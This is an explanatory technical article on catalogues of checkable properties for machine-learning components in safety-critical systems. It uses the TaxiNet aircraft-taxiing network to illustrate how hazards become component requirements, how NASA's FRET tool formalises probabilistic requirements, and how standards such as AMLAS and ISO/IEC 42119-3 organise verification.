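# Property catalogues for machine-learning components: what to check by verification, testing, simulation and synthesis

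## What a property catalogue for machine-learning components is

A property catalogue is an organised list of statements about a system that engineers may need to establish before anyone relies on it, with the technique or evidence suited to each. For a machine-learning (ML) component, the entries typically concern robustness (a small change in the input produces at most a small change in the output), the range of conditions the data cover, the failure rate in use, and how well people can understand the outputs. Developers can use the list to decide what to prove, test and measure, and assessors can use it to look for gaps.

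Space engineers compiled property catalogues for conventional systems before anyone compiled one for neural networks. The catalogues are needed more for neural networks, because a trained network doesn't come with the detailed specification that engineers use to check ordinary software.

### The missing specification

Developers of a conventional avionics program start from what the aircraft must do and break it down, level by level, until each requirement is detailed enough to code. Each piece of code then traces back to a requirement, so a reviewer can compare the program with a written account of correct behaviour. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns* that DO-178C, the aviation software standard, prescribes this traceability.

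Training interrupts the chain of written requirements. The developer still writes the high-level requirement, for example that the component shall estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, but nobody writes the rules that turn pixels into a distance. Instead, a learning algorithm adjusts thousands or millions of numerical parameters to fit example images with known answers. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the data encode the lower-level requirements, and that for functions such as perception, engineers cannot readily trace the written requirements down to them. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) describes the data set as, to some extent, an enumerated version of the high-level specification. For images, such a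 list covers very few of the possible inputs. A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels is a list of 216,000 numbers, and ten thousand labelled images specify the right answer only for those ten thousand images.

Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in their 2018 survey *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, think that writing the missing rules by hand is very hard, if not impossible, for a task that mimics human perception. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, in *CAMUS*, say that nobody can formally specify the distribution of possible inputs, so people who want to verify perception lack relevant properties to verify. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), an aviation case study, partly works around this by treating the data sets themselves as high-level requirements. Its developers link elements of the data sets to written data requirements and review a sample of the links. This documents why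 an image belongs in the set, but it provides no rule for images outside it.

The developer is left to choose particular statements that are precise enough to check and important enough to be worth checking. Each statement specifies only part of the component's behaviour, so the choice matters a good deal.

### TaxiNet, the running example

TaxiNet is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. Boeing developed it for the Assured Autonomy project of DARPA, the US defence research agency (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*). A neural network estimates the cross-track error and the heading error from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) defines the cross-track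 error as the horizontal distance between the nose wheel and the centreline, with a sign for left or right, and the heading error as the angle between the aircraft's heading and the direction of the runway. A conventional controller, which contains no learning, converts the two estimates into a steering command.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) divides the system into camera, network, controller and aircraft dynamics. The aircraft's true state *s* is its position and heading relative to the centreline. The camera turns *s* into an image, the network turns the image into an estimate *s*_est, the controller picks an action from *s*_est, and the dynamics determine the aircraft's next state. Then the camera takes another picture. The loop is closed because the network's outputs affect its later inputs.

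A simplified version in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) puts numbers on the loop. The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 metres per second. Write *p* for the cross-track position, θ for the heading error and φ for the steering angle. The controller computes

φ = −0.74*p* − 0.44θ

from the network's estimates of *p* and θ, and over each time step Δt the aircraft moves according to

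*p* ← *p* + *v*Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (*v*/*L*)Δt tan φ

where *v* is the speed and *L* the wheelbase. The minus signs turn the aircraft back towards the line. If the network overestimates *p* by one metre, the steering angle comes out 0.74 lower than it should, and the last equation carries that error into the aircraft's next heading.

Researchers have used several different networks for this task, so a result for one need not hold for another. Păsăreanu and colleagues analyse a 24-layer network that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. Asaadi and colleagues report the same input size but a network with roughly 100 layers and more than two million parameters. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) shrinks the images to 8 by 16 pixels and uses only 32 hidden units, partly because a verification tool can process a small network faster.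 *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces the aircraft with a small wheeled robot in a simulator.

### Basic terms

An ML component is a part of a larger system. It contains one or more trained models and the code that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. In TaxiNet, the model is the network, and the component also includes any code that scales the camera picture for the network or smooths the network's two estimates before the controller receives them.

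A requirement states what the system or component must do, usually in natural language. A property is a statement about a component, its data or its behaviour that is precise enough for a stated technique to check. For example, NASA's R-RAV project, whose network does a job similar to TaxiNet's, requires the network to be robust to small perturbations of the pixels (the requirement is reproduced by Mavridou and colleagues). Nobody can check this requirement as written. It becomes a property once someone specifies how large a perturbation counts as small and how far the output may move in response. One requirement may need several properties, as *Catalogue for System and Software Properties*, a description of a European space project, notes. Usage varies. Asaadi and colleagues use the term "assurance properties", which can be probabilistic, while *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted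 Autonomous Systems* (2024) uses "correctness properties" as an umbrella term that includes natural-language requirements.

Verification checks whether a component meets its specification, and validation checks whether that specification meets the real need. The ISO/IEC (2025) draft on verification and validation analysis of AI systems makes the same distinction, relating verification to specifications and validation to the needs of users and organisations. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" in a second sense. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) warn in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that "model validation" means the development team's repeated evaluation of a model during training, done to tune the training algorithm. An independent assessor may never have examined a model that is "validated" in this sense.

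The operational design domain (ODD) is the specified range of conditions in which a system or component is designed to work. Agogino and colleagues characterise it through parameters, which for TaxiNet might include the time of day, cloud cover and runway. Many properties hold only relative to an ODD. For example, an accuracy figure for clear mornings is not evidence of accuracy on overcast afternoons.

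### The level at which a property holds

Data properties concern the examples. Agogino and colleagues call a data set representative when it reflects the characteristics of a population in their true proportions, so a TaxiNet data set with no afternoon images is not representative if the aircraft taxis in the afternoon. Model properties concern the trained function from inputs to outputs, such as its average error on images not used in training. Component properties also cover the surrounding code and the target hardware. Developers often prune or convert a network before installing it, and Agogino and colleagues want its performance and robustness confirmed again afterwards. System properties concern what the whole aircraft does, such as whether it stays on the runway.

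Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. Suppose two networks for TaxiNet are each exactly one metre wrong about the aircraft's position in every image, so their average absolute errors are identical. Network A's errors are always to the same side, and the controller steers the aircraft onto a path one metre off the centreline. Network B's errors alternate between left and right, so the steering corrections largely cancel and the aircraft can stay close to the line. Seshia and colleagues make the general point that some misclassifications matter more than others, depending on the system around the network.

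### What an entry contains

A usable entry has a name, a precise statement of the property, the level at which the statement applies, a technique that can check it, and the evidence the technique produces. Agogino and colleagues define evidence as artefacts of development accompanied by factual assertions that someone else can verify. By that definition, a log from a verification tool can be evidence if it comes with a statement of which network and which inputs the tool covered, but the bare claim "the network is robust" is not.

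Mavridou and colleagues list another R-RAV requirement, that the network shall output a "sensible angle" between −90 and 90 degrees. The table below shows one entry, which adapts this requirement to TaxiNet's heading estimate.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Heading output range |
| Statement | For every image *x* of 360 × 200 pixels in three colours, with each value between 0 and 1, the heading estimate *f*(*x*) satisfies −90° ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ 90° |
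| Level | Model |
| Technique | Formal verification: compute bounds on the output over the whole set of inputs. Testing can find a violation but cannot rule one out |
| Evidence | Either a proof that no permitted image breaks the bound, or a particular image that does, with the version of the network and the settings of the tool |

The statement has the standard form of a program specification, in which a condition on the input guarantees a condition on the output. Seshia and colleagues cite existing work that analyses networks for properties of this type. The property is weak, because a network that outputs "zero degrees" for every picture satisfies it but would be useless for steering. A catalogue therefore also needs entries on accuracy.

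It also matters here whether the property is stated for the model or for the component. If the developer adds a line of code that cuts off any estimate beyond 90 degrees, the property holds for the component whether or not it holds for the model. The proof is then trivial, but if the network needed the cut-off, it has a fault that the component-level entry no longer reveals.

### From space standards to neural networks

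Catalogues for conventional systems arose because engineers knew what they wanted to check but found the formulas hard to write. In 1998 Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published a set of patterns, which are formula templates with blanks for the engineer to fill in. *Catalogue of System and Software Properties* (Bos, Bruintjes and Tonetta, 2016) uses a more restrictive method. It sorts technical requirements from European space standards into five types: context, configuration, interface, functional and quality. Under each type it lists the design attributes that engineers typically specify, such as reaction times and permitted ranges. It then defines 19 formal properties that follow automatically once a designer enters values for the attributes.

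Each row of Bos and colleagues' catalogue gives a name, the element of the design to which the property applies, a formula and a one-sentence explanation. Their "MonitorProperty" reads, slightly shortened:

G((*p* ∧ monitoring on ∧ data(*p*) ∉ range) → F≤u response)

G means "at all times" and F≤u means "within *u* time units". Whenever a value arrives outside its range while monitoring is on, the response event must follow within *u*. The designer supplies only the range, the response, the delay and the modes in which monitoring is on.

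For example, a spacecraft's attitude-control process sends a signal every second to a watchdog, a device that raises an alarm if the signal stops. The process has a failure mode, "dead", in which it sends nothing. The COMPASS software toolset generates the formulas from the designer's entries. It can then prove that two of them (no signal in dead mode, and an alarm after a missed signal) together imply a third, that a fault leads to an alarm.

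Bos and colleagues acknowledge that their catalogue is "very limited in expressiveness" compared with open patterns, that its taxonomy leans towards the space domain, and that it leaves out security. For neural networks, the larger obstacle is that every formula refers to something the designer can name in the model of the system, such as a mode or a numerical range. A designer can name the heading estimate this way, but not "an image in which the centreline is two metres to the left".

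The catalogue came from COMPASS's *CATSY* project of 2015 and 2016, which Space Systems Finland led. *Catalogue of System and Software Properties* (Jung, 2016), a presentation for the European Space Agency, lists the project alongside a parallel one that worked with standardised sentence templates for requirements.

In 2018, Seshia and colleagues found surprisingly little writing on which properties to specify for neural networks. They collected those that other researchers had used, often without stating them formally, including robustness, fairness and monotonicity (raising an input never lowers the output). In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues widened the scope from the network to its whole development, listing desired properties for each stage from data collection to deployment. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) also included "specifiability", the extent to which a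 list of requirements can describe the system correctly and completely, which makes the lack of a specification something to assess as well.

Catalogues for ordinary software have become machine-readable. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) presents five, with 116 requirements in total. They include a requirement only if, among other conditions, it is verifiable, comes from authoritative documentation and has an automated compatibility test. The lists for neural networks are looser, in that they give definitions and methods, organised in different ways, and leave the developer to supply the numbers for a particular system. Agogino and colleagues explicitly leave open how much evidence is enough.

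## From system requirements to checkable properties

The numbers that a catalogue leaves open must come from the system that will contain the component. For example, how far TaxiNet may misjudge the aircraft's position depends on the width of the taxiway and on what the controller does with a wrong estimate, neither of which is in a general list of neural-network properties. Safety engineers therefore start from the harm they want to prevent and work down through the system to the component, the model and the data.

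Two companion methods from the University of York describe how to get from system requirements to checkable properties. Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE) covers the whole autonomous system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers the ML component.

### From a hazard to a requirement on the component

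*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) describes SACE as a process with eight stages. In the first three, engineers define the operating context, look for hazardous scenarios within it, and write a safe operating concept, which includes the system safety requirements. In the fourth, they divide these requirements among the parts of the design, level by level. At each level they must explain why the lower requirements preserve the intent of the upper ones, because merely linking them does not show this. The other four stages cover the design, hazardous failures, operation outside the defined context, and verification.

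For the taxiing aircraft, the obvious hazard is running off the side of the runway, and the matching system requirement is that the aircraft shall stay on it. The engineers then have to work out how the network could contribute to the hazard, and guide words can help. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026), whose case study is a robot that helps people to dress, starts from a hazard analysis that used the guide words omission, commission, early, late and value. For TaxiNet, "omission" suggests a camera frame for which the network gives no estimate, "late" an estimate that arrives after the aircraft has moved on, and "value" an estimate that is wrong. An accuracy requirement would cover wrong estimates but not missing or late ones.

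AMLAS starts once the engineers have allocated safety requirements to the component. At this stage a requirement should not mention machine learning, because the component has to behave safely whatever technology implements it. The allocation also depends on the rest of the system, so the requirements on the network may be less demanding if a conventional sensor cross-checks it or a pilot can take over. However, Hawkins and colleagues want the analysis to allow for automation bias, the human tendency to trust an automatic output too much.

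The controller from the previous section shows how a limit on the aircraft becomes a limit on the network. Suppose the position estimate is always too high by *b* metres and the heading estimate is correct. The controller then computes

φ = −0.74(*p* + *b*) − 0.44θ

The aircraft stops drifting sideways when θ = 0 and stops turning when φ = 0, so it settles at *p* = −*b*, where its distance from the line equals the error in the estimate. In an example from Agogino and colleagues, the aircraft has left the taxiway once the cross-track error exceeds 8 metres. If the designers reserve 5 of those metres for gusts, short-lived errors and the aircraft's own width, a constant error in the estimate can be at most 3 metres. The 5 metres is an invented figure that a real project would have to justify, but a component requirement needs a calculation of this kind to support it.

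### Performance, robustness and data requirements

Developers cannot measure risk directly on a trained model, so under AMLAS they translate the allocated requirement into quantities they can measure. The resulting ML safety requirements must include requirements for both performance and robustness. Performance here means a quantitative score, such as classification accuracy or mean squared error. Robustness means that the model still performs well on inputs that resemble the training data but differ from it, for example because a road has flooded or a sensor has failed. The table traces the road-vehicle example in AMLAS from the requirement to the data, alongside an illustrative taxiing version.

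| Step | Road vehicle (AMLAS) | Taxiing aircraft (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Allocated requirement | At 50 metres from a crossing, identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position | Estimate the distance from the centreline well enough to keep the aircraft on the taxiway |
| ML safety requirement | No bounding box more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian | No lasting error above 3 metres in the cross-track estimate |
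| Performance | Position within 5 pixels; presence of a person detected with an accuracy of at least 0.93 | Error within 3 metres on a stated share of test images, and no long run of errors to one side |
| Robustness | Same performance over the defined range of lighting, and whatever the person's pose | Same performance over the hours and cloud cover in the ODD |
| Data | Samples in sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lighting; labels mark the edge of the pedestrian nearest the road | Images from every operating hour and both sides of the line; labels measured at the nose wheel |

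A single score is rarely enough. Hawkins and colleagues note that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph does less harm than misreading it as 70 mph, yet each counts as one error in an accuracy figure. They want the requirements to address the outputs the safety assessment has identified as dangerous, while keeping overall performance good enough for the system to be useful.

The data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. A relevance requirement might exclude aerial photographs from a car's training data, and an accuracy requirement might state where to place the label on a half-hidden pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate a lack of balance with a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure. Male patients supplied 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use it for both sexes. Agogino and colleagues give an example of incomplete data that is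 closer to taxiing. Their centreline-tracking network was trained only on images taken at 9 a.m., and its performance fell sharply after about 2 p.m., when light and shadows were different. A written requirement for images from every operating hour would have revealed the gap before training.

Under AMLAS, developers also validate the ML safety requirements before relying on them, usually through expert review or simulation. In a simulation, engineers build a system that meets the requirements and observe its behaviour. For taxiing, they could replace the network with a stand-in that always makes the largest error the requirements allow, in the most harmful direction. If the simulated aircraft leaves the runway, the requirements are too weak, and training a network to meet them would be wasted effort.

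Shahbeigi and Hawkins find that neither method gives detailed guidance on how to formulate a clear ML safety requirement, how to judge one, or how to demonstrate that it traces back to the system level. They also find that AMLAS identifies what a developer has to demonstrate but gives few techniques for doing so. Hawkins is himself the first author of AMLAS. In the pedestrian example, no step of the method produces the figures of 10%, 5 pixels and 0.93.

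### The NASA requirement patterns

One way to learn how to formulate such requirements is to look at those that engineers have already written. Farrell, Mavridou and Schumann (2023), in *Exploring Requirements for Software that Learns*, collected requirements from academic and industrial sources, in what they believe is the first work to present industrial requirement patterns for ML components. As Mavridou and colleagues reported a year later, the team analysed 770 requirements by hand, all from missions and industrial case studies that use AI components, and reduced them to 14 patterns. (Mavridou, in *Let’s speak FRETish*, a slide presentation on NASA's requirements tool, gives the number as 13.) The patterns leave out system details, and words in capitals mark the blanks:

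- "The sw shall achieve an average PARAMETER value of X."
- "The sw shall estimate PARAMETER to within +−X with a Y% confidence."
- "The sw shall detect CONDITION that implies EVENT is probable."

The estimation pattern nearly reproduces the illustrative taxiing requirement above when PARAMETER is "cross-track error" and X is 3 metres. Another pattern prescribes verifying a requirement by averaging the parameter over N repetitions.

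Most of the requirements the team collected involve probabilities, often stated as confidence, accuracy or an average. Traditional requirements usually allow only success or failure, but one such as "identify rocks with 80% accuracy" allows some wrong answers, so engineers need many trials or a probabilistic model to check it. Some requirements are too vague to check with any technique. For example, Mavridou's slides quote a requirement that the software determine a parameter "with a high level of confidence", which doesn't specify the level.

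### The taxiing requirements and their techniques

Mavridou and colleagues list two requirements from the literature on TaxiNet. The requirement that the aircraft shall not exceed a specified lateral offset from the centreline must hold 95% of the time, and the requirement that it shall not veer off the sides of the runway must hold 100% of the time. Each percentage is in a separate attribute, outside the text of the requirement. The other three requirements in the table below come from R-RAV, a similar NASA project.

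| Requirement | Source | Suitable technique | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral offset respected 95% of the time | TaxiNet literature | Closed-loop simulation with statistics, or probabilistic model checking | The offset results from many estimates and steering commands in sequence, and the requirement allows some failures |
| Runway never left | TaxiNet literature | Formal verification of a closed-loop model; simulation to search for violations | No finite number of successful runs establishes "never" |
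| Output angle between −90 and 90 degrees | R-RAV | Formal verification of the network | The condition is exact, covers every input and needs no labelled images |
| Accuracy of at least X% on training data and Y% on test data | R-RAV | Statistical evaluation on labelled data | Only labelled images have a known correct answer |
| Robustness to small pixel changes | R-RAV | Formal verification around chosen images; testing to find counterexamples | Even a tiny neighbourhood of one image holds too many variants to test individually |

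Checking the two requirements on the aircraft's path requires the whole control loop. The three R-RAV requirements concern the network alone, so a network that satisfies all three could still steer the aircraft off the runway.

A requirement that an aircraft stay within its permitted offset "95% of the time" can refer to the share of total time or the share of runs. If the aircraft exceeds the offset for 5 seconds in every 100-second taxi run, it stays within the limit for 95% of the total time, but in none of the runs does it do so throughout. Agogino and colleagues describe another kind of requirement, in which the percentage expresses the uncertainty of the verification result rather than the frequency of the event. Testers need to know which meaning the engineers intended before they can choose the right experiment.

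The accuracy requirement has a similar gap. R-RAV's network, like TaxiNet's, outputs numbers, and an estimated angle almost never equals the true one. "X% accuracy" is therefore checkable only with a tolerance, for example if an estimate counts as correct when it lies within 2 degrees of the true angle. Of the two percentages, accuracy on training data shows whether the network has fitted its examples, while accuracy on test data is evidence about new images, as long as they resemble the ones in the test set.

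### From a sentence to a formula

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) removes some of this ambiguity. Engineers write requirements in FRETish, a restricted form of English, and the tool translates each sentence into temporal logic, which uses operators such as G ("at all times"), as in the European space catalogue. Mavridou gives the example of an autopilot that "shall change states" from transition to standby when the pilot is in control. This requirement doesn't specify whether the rule applies every time the condition holds or only at the moment it becomes true, or whether the change must be instant. FRETish has separate wordings for these alternatives, so engineers have to choose between them.

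A FRETish sentence now has up to seven fields, of which the component, the word "shall" and the response are mandatory. Agogino and colleagues rewrite the requirement that the probability of leaving the taxiway "shall be extremely low" as "the aircraft shall with probability <= 0.001 eventually satisfy absReal(cte) > 8", where cte is the cross-track error in metres and absReal takes its absolute value.

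| Field | In the sentence | In the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (the modes in which the requirement applies) | omitted | no restriction |
| Condition (what triggers the response) | omitted | no trigger |
| Component | the aircraft | nothing; it records which component is responsible |
| Shall | shall | nothing; it marks the sentence as a requirement |
| Probability | with probability <= 0.001 | P≤0.001[ … ] |
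| Timing | eventually | F |
| Response | satisfy absReal(cte) > 8 | abs(cte) > 8 |

Put together, these give

P≤0.001[ F (abs(cte) > 8) ]

which means that the probability of the aircraft ever being more than 8 metres from the line is at most one in a thousand. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can evaluate a formula of this form on a model of the closed loop.

The translation also involves two choices. It sets "extremely low" at 0.001, whereas Mavridou and colleagues record the TaxiNet requirement on runway excursions as absolute. It also sets no time limit, so the meaning of 0.001 depends on how long an execution of the model lasts. If an execution is one taxi run, the requirement allows one excursion in a thousand runs. A requirement in *Probably FRET?*, by Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, avoids this problem by specifying a period: with a probability of at least 0.95, no error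 occurs in the next 1000 seconds. The formula is P≥0.95[ G≤1000 (¬error) ], where ¬ means "not".

A requirement written in precise notation can still be wrong. Agogino and colleagues also formalise the requirement that the aircraft should very rarely turn by more than 35 degrees. As printed, their FRETish version gives a probability of at most 0.002 to a heading error of *at most* 35 degrees, which would mean that the aircraft must almost never point roughly along the runway. The inequality is presumably a mistake. FRET's interactive simulator shows which behaviours over time satisfy a requirement, so running the sentence through it should expose an error of this kind.

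### How far the probabilistic extension has come

In 2024, Mavridou and colleagues described six fields for probabilistic FRETish and a translation framework that they were still building. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) presents a completed version. Classic FRET could combine eight options for scope, two for condition and ten for timing into 160 sentence templates, none of them probabilistic. The extended tool has 560 templates. It produces formulas in PCTL*, a temporal logic with a probability operator, in the format that PRISM and several other model checkers accept.

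The team had to decide where in the sentence the probability belongs. Suppose a requirement reads: whenever the camera is obstructed, the aircraft shall with probability at least 0.9 eventually stop. If the probability covers the whole sentence, the formula is

P≥0.9[ G (obstructed ⇒ F stopped) ]

Now imagine that obstructions occur in only 5% of runs and that the aircraft never stops when one does. The implication still holds in the other 95% of runs, because nothing triggers it there, so the aircraft meets the requirement while failing every time it matters. FRETish therefore places the probability directly before the timing, where it covers only what follows the condition:

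G (obstructed ⇒ P≥0.9[ F stopped ])

The same aircraft fails this version, because after an obstruction the probability of stopping is zero.

The 2025 paper proves that the generated formulas are well formed and uses testing to check that they mean the same as the sentences. The tool generates random models, works out the expected answer for each template independently, and compares it with PRISM's answer. The evaluation covers 334 requirements from the literature, public repositories and an industrial case study by RTX, an aerospace company, on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing. This is good evidence that the language can express requirements that engineers have written elsewhere.

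Chakraborty and colleagues applied FRET to 146 requirements from the hazard analysis of a dressing robot. The team split sentences that contained several obligations and merged those that expressed the same behaviour, which left 117 distinct FRETish requirements. The work took ten weeks and about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot, whose laboratory experience supplied the missing quantities. "Timely" became 5 ticks of the system clock in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, and "a high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. To formalise the requirements, the team had to state these values, but formalisation can't show that the values are right, for example that a robot that misses one potential collision in ten is safe enough.

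FRET can also check whether a set of requirements is realisable, meaning that some system could satisfy all of them whatever inputs it receives. Mavridou's autopilot requirements fail this check because two of them can conflict. One moves the autopilot from transition to standby when the pilot is in control, the other moves it from transition to nominal when the system is supported and the sensor data are good, and both conditions can hold at once. As of 2024, according to Agogino and colleagues, FRET could run this check only on requirements without probabilities, although an extension was planned. That excludes many requirements engineers write for learned components. The same team found that data requirements, such as completeness over real weather and terrain, are usually not formal properties, so for now they stay in ordinary language.

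### Concepts that resist specification

Like the formulas of the space catalogue, FRETish can refer only to things that the designer can name and a tool can evaluate. "Pedestrian" is hard to define in this way because it is unclear whether the word includes someone on a scooter, a cyclist pushing a bicycle, or a person lying in the road. Shahbeigi and Hawkins report the view that the concept is inherently unspecifiable, and the difficulty also affects the data, because labellers apply their own understanding of the word.

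Hawkins and colleagues cite an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people labelled the same set of web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their second labels agreed with their first. A network that reproduced a labeller's first set perfectly would therefore average only 81% against the second set, and nobody could use those labels to show that it meets a requirement of 93%. People may well be more consistent about whether a photograph contains a person, since the categories of web pages are often a matter of opinion. Hawkins and colleagues also cite a medical example, which is closer to a safety application. When researchers replaced labels set by a majority vote of three retinal specialists with labels that the same specialists had agreed through adjudication, the same model's errors fell by 30% in relative terms. So inconsistent labels matter there too, and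 a better procedure can remove part of the inconsistency. Kulesza and colleagues likewise improved consistency with a structured labelling tool.

Salay and Czarnecki, whose work Shahbeigi and Hawkins review, reply to the objection with partial specification. Developers can write down conditions that any acceptable component must meet, without a definition that settles every case. For example, a description of the human body as a jointed wireframe covers much of what pedestrians look like without defining the word. Another approach in the survey specifies a robustness requirement without describing the object, by using people as the reference. If a human driver can still recognise an object after a change to the image, the network must recognise it too.

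Shahbeigi and Hawkins accept partial specification as workable, but they add that it is hard to say when one is sufficient, and that monitoring during operation has to cover what it omits. For example, the range and robustness requirements for taxiing, and the requirement in Agogino and colleagues' list that the output should not fluctuate, are all partial specifications, and none of them describes what a centreline looks like. The network that outputs zero for every image, which met the range requirement in the previous section, meets all three. The accuracy requirement rules it out but depends on labelled data.

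How much this matters depends on the component. TaxiNet's labels are distances and angles, which engineers can measure or read from a simulator, so the one requirement that depends on labels has a firm basis. A pedestrian detector's most dangerous failure is missing a person, and a requirement against that failure must refer to the concept of a person. Partial specifications can rule out many of the detector's other faults, such as boxes of impossible size. For missed people, the developer still depends on labellers and should at least measure how much they agree before setting an accuracy threshold.

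### What happens to traceability

According to Agogino and colleagues, the links between requirements and code in conventional avionics support two claims. Tracing requirements to code helps show that the software covers its requirements. Tracing code back to requirements helps show that the software's functions do not contribute to safety effects at the aircraft level, since code that serves no requirement may be an unintended function.

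When data replace the low-level requirements, the downward links become weaker. A developer can trace the requirement "operate in the afternoon" to a data requirement and then to a folder of afternoon images. This shows that the network could have learned the behaviour, but only a test can show whether it did. The upward links largely disappear. None of the network's two million parameters serves a particular requirement on its own, so a reviewer cannot find unrequested functions by looking for parameters that serve no requirement. For example, inspecting the parameters one by one would not reveal that the network has learned to judge its position from the shadow of a nearby building.

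Hawkins and colleagues observe that some developers find it attractive to leave requirements implicit in the data because it saves them from writing everything down. They consider this a serious problem for rare events. A data set may contain few or no examples of the situations that lead to accidents, but the developer must still show that the system controls the risk. Retraining adds to the problem because it changes the network's parameters but not the requirements, so earlier evidence about the network's behaviour may no longer apply. Developers cannot rely on performance scores instead because, as Agogino and colleagues note, these do not readily relate to safety objectives.

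Shahbeigi and Hawkins found few concrete remedies. Aravantinos and Diehl proposed in 2018 to replace low-level requirements with data sets, network architectures and training settings, together with a model of how well the data cover the operating domain, but Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider the proposal too sketchy to assess. Husen and colleagues connect six kinds of model in a matrix without explaining why the connected elements belong together. Shahbeigi and Hawkins favour satisfaction arguments, an idea from conventional requirements engineering, in which each link has a written reason why the lower item is enough to meet the upper one. For TaxiNet, such an argument could connect the 3-metre limit to the controller calculation above it and to the afternoon images and test results below it. After retraining, the developer would know which results to produce again, although the argument would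 not reveal a function that nobody had asked for.

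## How catalogues arrange their properties

Once developers have derived a requirement, such as the 3-metre limit on TaxiNet's position error, they can consult published catalogues for properties that would support it. Catalogues differ in whether they sort these properties by technique, stage of development, the object that has the property, logical form or general quality. The arrangement affects which gaps a developer notices. For example, a developer using a list with one heading per technique will easily see that nobody has planned a simulation, but may not notice that nobody has checked the data.

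### By technique: ISO/IEC 42119-3

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of technical specification 42119-3, sorts its guidance on "V&V analysis" (verification and validation) by technique into formal methods, simulation and evaluation. It excludes testing because V&V analysis "complements but does not involve testing". The formal methods are abstract interpretation (which computes safe over-estimates of a network's possible outputs), constraint solving and model checking. The simulation clause focuses mainly on software that controls machinery, such as self-driving cars. Evaluation includes benchmarks and statistical analysis.

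This arrangement helps with staffing and scheduling. A project can use formal methods early and throughout development, but it can't run simulations until it has a prototype. According to the draft, the more thorough formal methods generally require more expertise.

This arrangement is less useful to a developer who starts from a property. Robustness, for instance, appears under both formal methods and simulation, and nothing ensures that the word means the same in both places. The coverage is also uneven. Formal methods take up about seven pages and evaluation no more than one, although the draft refers to a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 25058, for evaluation and adds non-binding annexes on calibration, explainability and benchmarking. Of the three methods, only evaluation can check TaxiNet's accuracy requirement on real images.

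Testing is hard to separate from the other methods. The draft's examples of evaluation include user acceptance testing, and its objectives for formal methods include "bias and fairness testing" where someone has modelled the bias mathematically. Measuring TaxiNet's average error on images kept out of its training would count as evaluation under the draft, but Agogino and colleagues would call it testing.

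The draft correctly says that a sound verifier never reports that a false property holds, and that a complete verifier always confirms a true property. But just before these definitions, it describes soundness as identifying all valid behaviours and completeness as identifying all invalid ones, which is the reverse and needs to be corrected.

The specification is not yet final. National bodies voted on the draft between 18 July and 12 September 2025, and in October ISO's record showed that it had gone back to the committee but gave no reason. ISO registered a revised draft, 42119-3.2, for formal approval (stage 50.00) on 6 February 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2026). The revision keeps the division into formal methods, simulation and evaluation. The companion volume on testing, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence —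 Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), came out in November 2025.

### By stage of development

Ashmore and colleagues divide the life of an ML component into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. For each stage they list desiderata, or qualities that its output should have. Data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. A model should be performant, robust, reusable and interpretable. Verification should be comprehensive, relevant to the operating context and comprehensible. A deployed model should be fit for purpose, tolerated (the system can cope with its occasional errors) and adaptable.

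The entries for verification are unusual because they concern the evidence, not the component. Suppose a team tests TaxiNet on 10,000 images, all taken on one clear morning. The network may be excellent, but the verification is not comprehensive, and a list of only the network's properties would not include this fault.

Arranging properties by stage also makes clear what to do after a failed check. If the model's error on new data is too high, the developers return to model learning or data management, depending on the verification result. The verification data can include cases that the team chose to demonstrate a particular point, which would make them inappropriate as training data. For TaxiNet, these might be images of a long skid mark running parallel to the centreline.

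The disadvantage is that a property can matter at several stages but appear under only one. Robustness is a desired property of model learning, but the evidence for it comes from verification, and the network can lose it when developers convert it for the aircraft's hardware. A team that marked robustness as done at the learning stage could miss this later loss.

### By object: the model or the data

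Agogino and colleagues sort properties by the object that has them. Their main model properties are robustness and generalisability. A model generalises if it performs as required on inputs from its ODD that were not used in its development. Their data properties are representativeness, relevance, completeness, accuracy, balance, bias and validity. Data are valid if they are representative and relevant, and both depend on accuracy and completeness.

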